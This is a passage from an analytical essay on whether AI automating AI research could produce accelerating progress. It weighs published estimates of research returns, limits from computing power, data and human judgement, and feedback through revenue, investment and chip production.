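The condition depends on what the latest ECI point added, but the 9% figure is an average over sixteen points. Suppose that uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The total rise would be the same, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, and the product over that stretch would have been 1.06. We cannot distinguish this from a steady rise with two surveys a year apart.

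Cunningham and colleagues expect the later points to have added more. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 could help a researcher with anything. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing power that goes to coding agents is further evidence, because a company would be unlikely to make that change unless agents had become more useful.

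In their model, the rise may come from companies putting a larger share of research spending into running AI. If research effort depends on both the number of AI researchers and how capable each one is, the middle term equals γ × *S*, where *S* is that share and γ measures how much an extra ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. When agents become worth using, companies spend more on them, so *S* rises and each further gain in capability affects a larger part of the research.

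This formula gives a lower estimate of the middle term than the surveys do. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI, an extra point adds only 1.5% to 3%, and the product is between 0.1 and 0.2. With a return to research of 1, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, even if γ were 0.3. If γ were 0.15, the whole budget would not quite be enough.

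The results of the two methods are hard to reconcile. An increase of 9% per point would require AI to account for at least 29% of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low. Either the staff overestimate their uplift or the old value of γ is too small for today's agents. The old value could well be too small, since it comes from two separate studies of different tasks and earlier models.

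Anthropic's polls from October 2026 provide a rough check on more recent months. Staff reported an average uplift of twelvefold, which equals the threshold for a 16-point gain, but they were reporting on a stronger internal model. If that model were 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threshold would be 40-fold.

The change in uplift is a more useful measure. Staff said that their uplift had doubled in a few months, but a doubling meets the condition only if models gain no more than 4.5 ECI points in that time. At the older trend of about 15.5 points a year in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, models would gain about 5 points in four months, and the product would be 0.87. At the article's faster rate of 28.8 points a year for recent models, it would be 0.47. So if the return to research is 1, the product is below 1 even when calculated from these polls, which probably exaggerate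 uplift, though 1 is within reach.

One experiment suggests that spending more on agents may not raise research effort for long. In July 2026, METR compared how well people and agents could speed up the training of a small language model. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but made almost no progress after the first few thousand dollars. The experiment covered only one task, and most of the agent results came from a single run, but the findings are consistent with agents quickly using up the improvements that are easy for them to find.

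### A calibration that looks further ahead

Six weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, Tadepalli produced a calibration with a less conclusive result. Tadepalli looked at a later stage and estimated whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at the present rate. For that to happen, both of Tadepalli's measures, for efficiency and for capability, have to exceed 1.

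Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen, and found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year on average. The staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Tadepalli estimated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removed the horizon growth that came from more computing power and got a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

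Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on how wide each input's range is.

Tadepalli's calculation looks too favourable on the capability side. The horizon of the best models grew roughly tenfold in the year after o3. Under Tadepalli's central estimate, that would have removed about 95% of the work that only people could do, and even the lowest value in the range would have removed 70%. Yet Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Real research contains many short but messy tasks, and a model can fail at these however long its horizon is. If AI takes over research more slowly than the calculation assumes, capability could be the weaker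 side in more than the 20% of draws that Tadepalli found.

The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. They agree that the return to research is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI does not yet add enough to research for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli finds that once AI does nearly all of the research, whether the loop sustains itself could be a close call.

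### The data that would settle it

Much of this uncertainty comes from facts that AI companies know or could find out. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, among other things:

- the computing power that went into training each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing;
- total research spending each year, with an index of the prices they pay;
- spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by area and over time;
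- staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and senior staff separate from junior;
- estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training;
- results of trials that measure how much a more capable model adds to productivity;
- the performance of AI systems working alone on real training problems.

They also suggest experiments that give teams different amounts of staff and computing power. As a cheap substitute, companies could ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

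Companies have started to publish more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out nine days before the paper, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a larger supply of computing power, so the figure can't show how much of it came from AI.

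Tadepalli would start with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulation, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. That makes it the most useful figure for predicting what would happen if AI did nearly all the research. Companies could publish the training data needed to estimate it without running any new studies.

A trial of the middle term would narrow the range of answers to whether the feedback is strong enough now more than a better estimate of efficiency growth would. Estimates of efficiency growth run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which changes the product by a factor of 2.5. The possible values of the middle term in this section run from 1.5% to 18% a point, which changes the product by a factor of about 12. The METR note also names the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain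 link.

Such a trial could give each of several similar research teams one of two models five ECI points apart. If each point adds 9%, the teams with the better model should get about 1.5 times as much research done as the others. At the threshold, they should get about 2.2 times as much done. Both groups would have AI, so they would have less reason to hold back tasks than the developers in METR's second trial. The teams would have to work on whole projects, with a fixed budget for experiments, because writing code faster counts only if it leads to better algorithms.

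## Limits set by computing power, data and human judgement

AI can multiply the thinking that goes into AI research much faster than a company can multiply its chips. The simplest models of the feedback loop combine thinking and chips into one quantity, research effort, so they can't show what happens when thinking grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same. Sceptics expect the scarcer inputs to limit the feedback loop. Some of the limits they point to would prevent any acceleration in progress, while others would only delay it or end it after a spurt.

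### Experiments

Suppose a research team has 100 ideas a month and enough chips for 100 experiments. If every result takes one idea and one experiment, the team gets 100 results. AI that raises the number of ideas to 1,000 doesn't help, because 900 of them go untested. Economists call such inputs complements. But the team might be able to replace some experiments with reasoning, for instance by predicting an experiment's outcome from earlier ones. The two inputs would then be substitutes.

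The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 if the inputs work only in fixed proportions, below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when only the amount of thinking grows, assuming thinking and chips start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
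|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means once AI can do a researcher's whole job. If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1, as in the simple model. If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. With an *r* of 1.2 and a labour share of two-thirds, the product is 0.8 and progress slows. If the elasticity is below 1, extra thinking can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as the technology advanced, but then a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

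They estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. In the first version of the analysis, computing power per employee rose by more than relative prices changed, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes.

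The second version counts experiments close to the size of a company's best models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as we would expect if labour couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so experiments and labour appear to work only in fixed proportions.

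Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error of that size would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first version's elasticity fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

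To the objection that limited computing power would hold back experiments, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This reply holds only if experiments of a fixed size remain useful. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten experiments as large as its best model. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, it could run 100 experiments of that size. But if it also uses the new efficiency to build a best model that is ten times as demanding, it can still run only ten full-sized experiments. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that a company with a "GPT-12" might learn little from experiments the size of GPT-3.

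Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate, however good, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It gives the company a one-time increase in useful experiments. For extrapolation to provide further increases, AI would have to keep getting better at it.

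Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find other ways to use less computing power. They could catch mistakes in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, or concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as prompting. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests provide some evidence for this. In them, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power, though only on problems small enough for a single chip.

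Limited computing power would prevent self-sustaining acceleration if thinking can't substitute for large experiments. Automating the researchers would then bring only a one-time jump in the pace of progress. If AI can keep replacing large experiments with careful reasoning and small experiments, the limit would only slow the acceleration.

### The length of a training run

The largest training runs take months, and a new model can't help with research until its run has finished. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model.

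If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. At 90%, they would fit into 20 months. Runs could not shrink towards nothing in practice, for the reasons Ord gives, and any gain used to shorten runs can't also be used to increase capability. But progress can accelerate without runs becoming that short. Davidson estimated with a rough model that retraining would make the period between the first fully automated AI research and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. This limit would therefore delay an acceleration but probably not prevent it.

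### Gains that depend on scale

The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency used in the calibrations comes from a period when companies were training ever larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of that gain would have been possible without the growth in computing power. The estimate they re-examined implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

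Researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. All the tested changes together made training only about 8 times as efficient.

Much larger gains appeared when they varied the scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older network design, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher level, which took more computing power to reach. When they extended the curves to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, even an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total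 gain of about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it comes from the two changes that depend on scale.

An advance of this kind can look like steady research progress even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one on the chips a company has now, four times as efficient with ten times the chips, and eight times with a hundred times the chips. The measured advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in chips, but stays at two if the company buys no more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing modern models would gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

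If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of these results, estimates that efficiency at a fixed scale doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7. Most of that fixed-scale progress came from the transformer. Halving the rate of progress also halves *r*. The best estimates put *r* near 1, so Forethought accepts in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that halving it could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone.

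An advance like the transformer looks much less impressive in a small test, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might overlook a successor to the transformer. This weakens the argument that small experiments can replace large ones.

The best reply is that researchers found methods that benefit from scale because computing power was growing. Eth and Davidson note that the supply of chips was growing much faster than the number of researchers, so the field favoured methods that used a lot of computing power. If millions of AI researchers had to share a fixed number of chips, they would have strong reason to look for methods that use more thought and less computing power. We can't tell from the historical record how much they would find, because nobody has searched with so many researchers per chip. But they would lose the new, easy gains that came with each increase in scale, which is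 one reason Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of *r*.

Forethought adds that an explosion starting with much more computing power than today's might lead to the discovery of many methods that have never been useful before. The size of the scale effect is also uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted published results from many models and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their models had at most 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate very far to reach the scale of 2023. Their study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a major source of progress.

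If this limit is as strong as they suggest, it would probably prevent acceleration while the stock of chips stayed fixed, but it would do much less to prevent it if the chip supply kept growing.

### The easy gains come first

Even with enough chips, AI might use up the improvements within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower part of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach all of it. The share of apples left is

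λe^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H),

where λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose there are 100 apples, 60 of them low enough for the robot to reach. Each $1,000 pays for the robot to pick half of the remaining low apples, or for people to pick 10% of all the remaining apples.

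| Spending | Apples left, robot only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 70 | 90 |
| $3,000 | 47.5 | 72.9 |
| $6,000 | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| $9,000 | 40.1 | 38.7 |

The robot is far ahead at first, but people overtake it by the time $9,000 has been spent on each. The best plan is to spend $3,000 on the robot and then switch to people, because a fourth $1,000 would pick 4.75 more apples if spent on people and 3.75 if spent on the robot. Spending the first $3,000 on the robot picks as many apples as spending about $7,000 on people. After the switch, people pick 10% of the remaining apples per $1,000, the same rate as without the robot, so the robot gives the work a head start but doesn't permanently speed it up. Running the robot again wouldn't repeat the gain, because few low apples are left.

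A better AI model can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so each release could bring another jump in progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work. Human discoveries can also make new improvements possible for AI to find, which their simple model leaves out.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from the spring of 2026. By then, entrants in a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible had set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human idea, a new method of adjusting the weights during training, had cut the time by 21%, and AI companies later adopted it for much larger models. Two of the improvements contributed by AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could improve a well-optimised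 program by as much as a professional could in roughly a week to a month. Stronger models have come out since, but METR found a similar limit in July, when agents in its experiment stopped making progress after the first few thousand dollars.

The model can also describe a feedback loop if each apple the robot eats makes it a centimetre taller. If every further centimetre of tree holds 1.2 apples, eating 100 apples brings another 120 within reach, and eating those brings 144. If a centimetre holds only 0.8 apples, the robot gets 80 more, then 64, and gradually stops growing. The number of new apples that each apple brings within reach works like an epidemic's reproduction number. It can change with height, so a robot that grows quickly through a dense part of the tree may stop below a bare stretch.

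Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and describe two further causes. First, AI may improve only part of the process. If half the cost of training comes from a part that AI can't improve, making the other half a hundred times cheaper still leaves 50.5% of the original cost. Second, there may be little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

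This limit is the most likely to allow a real acceleration and then end it. It would prevent an acceleration only if too few improvements were within reach at the start. After one ends, a new kind of idea could start another.

### Data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that, in his experience, much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Forecasters use the term for all of AI's gains that more computing power doesn't explain. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model whose design and training setup are almost identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023. He thinks Qwen3 is vastly better almost entirely because its developers used more training data and chose data much closer to the tasks people care about, including large amounts of artificially generated mathematics and code. Llama 2 had learned mostly from ordinary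 web pages.

If Millidge is right, an AI that is brilliant at designing algorithms may still lack what it needs to keep improving. Companies pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning, and they build copies of websites where agents can practise. Millidge doubts that covering one skill after another would suddenly lead to superintelligence. He says his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see whether the designs or the data make the bigger difference.

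Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one recipe and one dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period (about 3.6 doublings), and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 1.9 doublings).

This supports Millidge, but only for small models in the first stage of training. Patel and Han point out that larger models may gain less from careful filtering, and that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. They didn't test reinforcement learning or artificially generated data. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from selecting more carefully from a fixed stock are limited.

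The importance of data doesn't in itself prevent runaway self-improvement, because AI could also speed up the work on data. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results.

Today a company can improve its training data by collecting good existing examples or paying experts to make more. Forethought argues that once AI surpasses the best human work, it would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. New methods would also lack training data. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, so the next model might learn the new method less well than the transformer.

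Forethought thinks that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and poor data makes each of them 50% longer. They would then take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, still getting shorter. The argument assumes that the slowdown stays at 50%. If poor data instead multiplied the length of the first step by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by about 3.4, the steps would take about 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow. That could happen if AI found it harder and harder to check work that no person could do. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement, not a result based on measurements of superhuman data.

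A shortage of data could cause a longer delay before an explosion begins. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but hardly any record of how good researchers decide what to work on. If skills learned in one kind of practice task transfer poorly to others, companies may have to build tasks for most parts of AI research before AI can take over that research.

### Choosing what to work on

People seem most likely to keep the part of research that depends on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might help with only part of the research process, for example because it lacks "taste". Cunningham and Shetty report that Karpathy found the agents in his autoresearch project "cagey" about open-ended ideas. If human judgement took up 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up of research to 20-fold, however fast AI did the rest, and the acceleration would end after a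 short burst.

But the part of the work that needs people can change. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models are quickly getting more efficient at choosing experiments, though in Anthropic's test even the best model barely beat guessing when choosing between whole projects. The difference may come from the feedback available for training. An experiment produces a score within hours, while the value of a research direction can take years to become clear, and even experts disagree about it. If AI is slow to learn this kind of judgement, the need for people would delay an acceleration. It would end one only if AI never became able to do some necessary part of the work.

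### Acceleration in only some abilities

The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. For the loop to accelerate, only the narrow abilities have to feed back into AI research. They could include much of coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

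For example, suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If they raise broad ability by 10%, 5% and 2.5%, then broad ability's growth falls from 10% a year to 6.7% and then 4.4%, even though the doublings are coming faster. Broad ability accelerates only if the gain from each doubling shrinks proportionally less than the time each doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains might shrink if other work requires data that AI companies don't have. They add that progress on easily checked tasks could eventually improve AI at the other work too.

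Forethought expects progress in AI research skills to spread to other abilities. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning method behind one of the best chess programs, mastered both games. Similarly, AI might use its research skills to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, then apply it to other jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. This is a good argument that progress need not stay narrow, but it assumes that such a learning method exists and that employers would hand over the data. Until AI has both the method and the data, progress would still accelerate, but only in the abilities used to improve AI.

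In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Many heads of AI companies, they say, believe instead that superintelligence would easily overcome the obstacles to social change.

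Slow organisations would delay the effects of faster AI progress on society, but they wouldn't necessarily slow the research behind it. An AI company could double its efficiency every month while hospitals and courts took years to adopt the results. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. That gap could limit recursive self-improvement, because some of the most important decisions in AI research are open-ended.

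## Feedback through revenue, investment and chips

Several of the limits on the software loop apply most strongly when the stock of chips is fixed. But AI companies keep buying chips, partly with revenue from selling AI. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on chips and training data for the next model. This loop would work even if no AI system took part in research.

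The sceptics who answered Schrittwieser expected this money to run out. They also argued that the effort behind AI progress comes from outside AI, which is only partly right. When customers pay for a model and the company spends the money on chips, the model has helped make its successor more capable. The money comes from outside only if investors are paying for growth that AI revenue doesn't yet cover.

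Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have some feedback. Sales of solar panels, for example, help make the panels cheaper. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI revenue funds some of AI's growth and still say that AI is more like solar power than a virus. Unlike the spread of a virus, AI's growth depends on people's expectations, because someone has to decide whether to buy each chip based on how much revenue they expect from AI.

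### How much of the spending revenue covers

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. (Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but the research firm Sacra attributes $94 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.) OpenAI's revenue covered a little under half of its operating costs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

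The strength of the loop depends on how much revenue each extra dollar of computing brings in. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing and infrastructure costs in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. These ratios imply that computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or about $1.26 for each extra dollar of computing. But total costs rose by $6.9 billion, more than revenue did. One reason was $5 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

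The loop looks stronger over a full year. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic took in about 60 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. In the same months of 2026, it took in about $1.77. These figures don't show how much of the revenue the computing caused, because a company also needs more chips when it has more customers. Only the chips used to make better models contribute to the loop.

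Much larger companies own most of the new data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was about 13% of that quarter's spending. This comparison understates what AI earns, since the four companies also sell AI to other customers and use it to target advertising. But the four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than all their operations generated, including shopping and advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations.

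Such a gap doesn't prove that the investment is failing. Suppose every dollar spent on data centres earns itself back, but only after two years. If spending grows by 84% a year, today's revenue reflects the spending of two years ago, which was only 30% of today's. Investors in a fast-growing industry would therefore see the same large shortfall whether every project was going to succeed or most were going to fail, and they would have to wait to find out which.

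The stock of computing power has grown even faster than the spending. It has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Spending growth of 84% a year would account for about half of this on a logarithmic scale. The rest presumably comes from chips that do more work per dollar and from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on AI.

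### Investors can change their minds

Expectations about AI change much faster than its revenue. In early October 2026, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, some suggested $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two weeks later the shares began trading and the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion, although the usefulness of Anthropic's models had not fallen and recovered in the same way.

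WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the listing and a private sale of shares raised more than $107 billion. That would pay for more than two and a half years of computing at the third quarter's rate of spending. How much computing power a company can buy can therefore depend heavily on investors' confidence during the few weeks when it sells shares.

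Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. The buyers in the private sale, which raised $26 billion, included Nvidia, AMD, Google and other companies that make chips or provide computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends it on the same maker's chips, the chip maker records $1 billion in sales funded by its own investment rather than by AI users. The AI company still gets the chips and may make a better model with them, but the sales are poor evidence of demand for AI.

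In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Customers seemed more committed, as none of the 180 technology executives at large American companies surveyed by PYMNTS between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets.

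Fear can slow both an epidemic and AI investment, but the investment loop can also run in reverse. If investors lose confidence, companies buy fewer chips, their next models improve less, and investors have more reason to doubt the companies.

### Forethought's three loops

Chip companies now pay people to design and make the chips that AI companies order. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over this work as well as AI research. It describes one loop in which AI improves software, another in which AI designs better chips, and a third in which AI and robots build more chips. The table gives Forethought's very rough estimates. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

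| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

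The feedback loop through chips is the slowest, but it has the best chance of accelerating. Software can change quickly, but its returns to research may well be below 1, while returns to research in chip technology have historically been about 5. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, if there are enough raw materials. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate. Robots that build robots would also multiply much more like a virus than today's models do.

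Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI runs both the software and chip technology loops, and at about 90% if it runs all three loops. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

The estimates of how far each loop could go are even rougher. Forethought supposes that the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as people, and Forethought guesses that another seven might be possible. Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with present methods, and by about six before they approached a physical limit on the energy that ordinary computation requires. Chip production could grow until it used up the energy available on Earth.

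Even if software feedback turns out to be too weak, progress could still accelerate later. In what Forethought calls the gradual scenario, AI progresses at about the pace of 2020–2024 until robots can expand chip production, and then speeds up over many years. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and stalls, and the chip loops slowly take over. Forethought thinks progress might eventually become a hundred times as fast as in recent years, with effective computing power doubling every day or so. As evidence that hardware could multiply so fast, it notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. This shows that physics allows such growth, but not that anyone could make chip factories multiply that fast.

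### Loops that are strong enough only together

Forethought mostly estimates the loops one at a time. Davidson and colleagues' network model combines the feedback between fields of research with the revenue loop, in which higher output pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

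Suppose a dollar spent on AI brings back 50 cents through goods and services, 30 cents through better algorithms and 25 cents through better chips. No single loop returns the whole dollar, but together they return $1.05. The economy can then spend more on AI in each round, just as two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.8 can sustain growth by exchanging ideas.

Davidson and colleagues need only three quantities to work out whether an economy is above the threshold: the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

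The figure of 13% seems less strange given how much of the growth in the model comes from research. Because workers receive about two-thirds of income, doubling all the machines in an economy without AI would raise output by about 26%. If AI could do 13% of the workers' tasks, doubling both the machines and the AI workers would raise output by about 34%. Better technology would have to raise output by another 49% to double it. The chip industry contributes most to this technological improvement, because its returns to research have been so high. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

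Davidson and colleagues say that just above the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite in the equations. But in a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, this takes less than six years.

Both results assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. This means an economy can always make up for a shortage of work that only people can do by having AI do more of everything else, though the amount of AI work needed keeps growing as the shortage worsens. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another common assumption in such models, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Some research can't be split into parts that people or AI systems can do at the same time. The essay still concludes that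 automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

### Tasks that only people can do

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most of these models, thinks an elasticity of 1 is too high. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as "weak links", with an elasticity of 0.3, so that the scarcest tasks limit the output of the whole economy. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

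(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table shows the resulting gain for software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and for half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy.

| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited output from half of all work |
|---|---|---|
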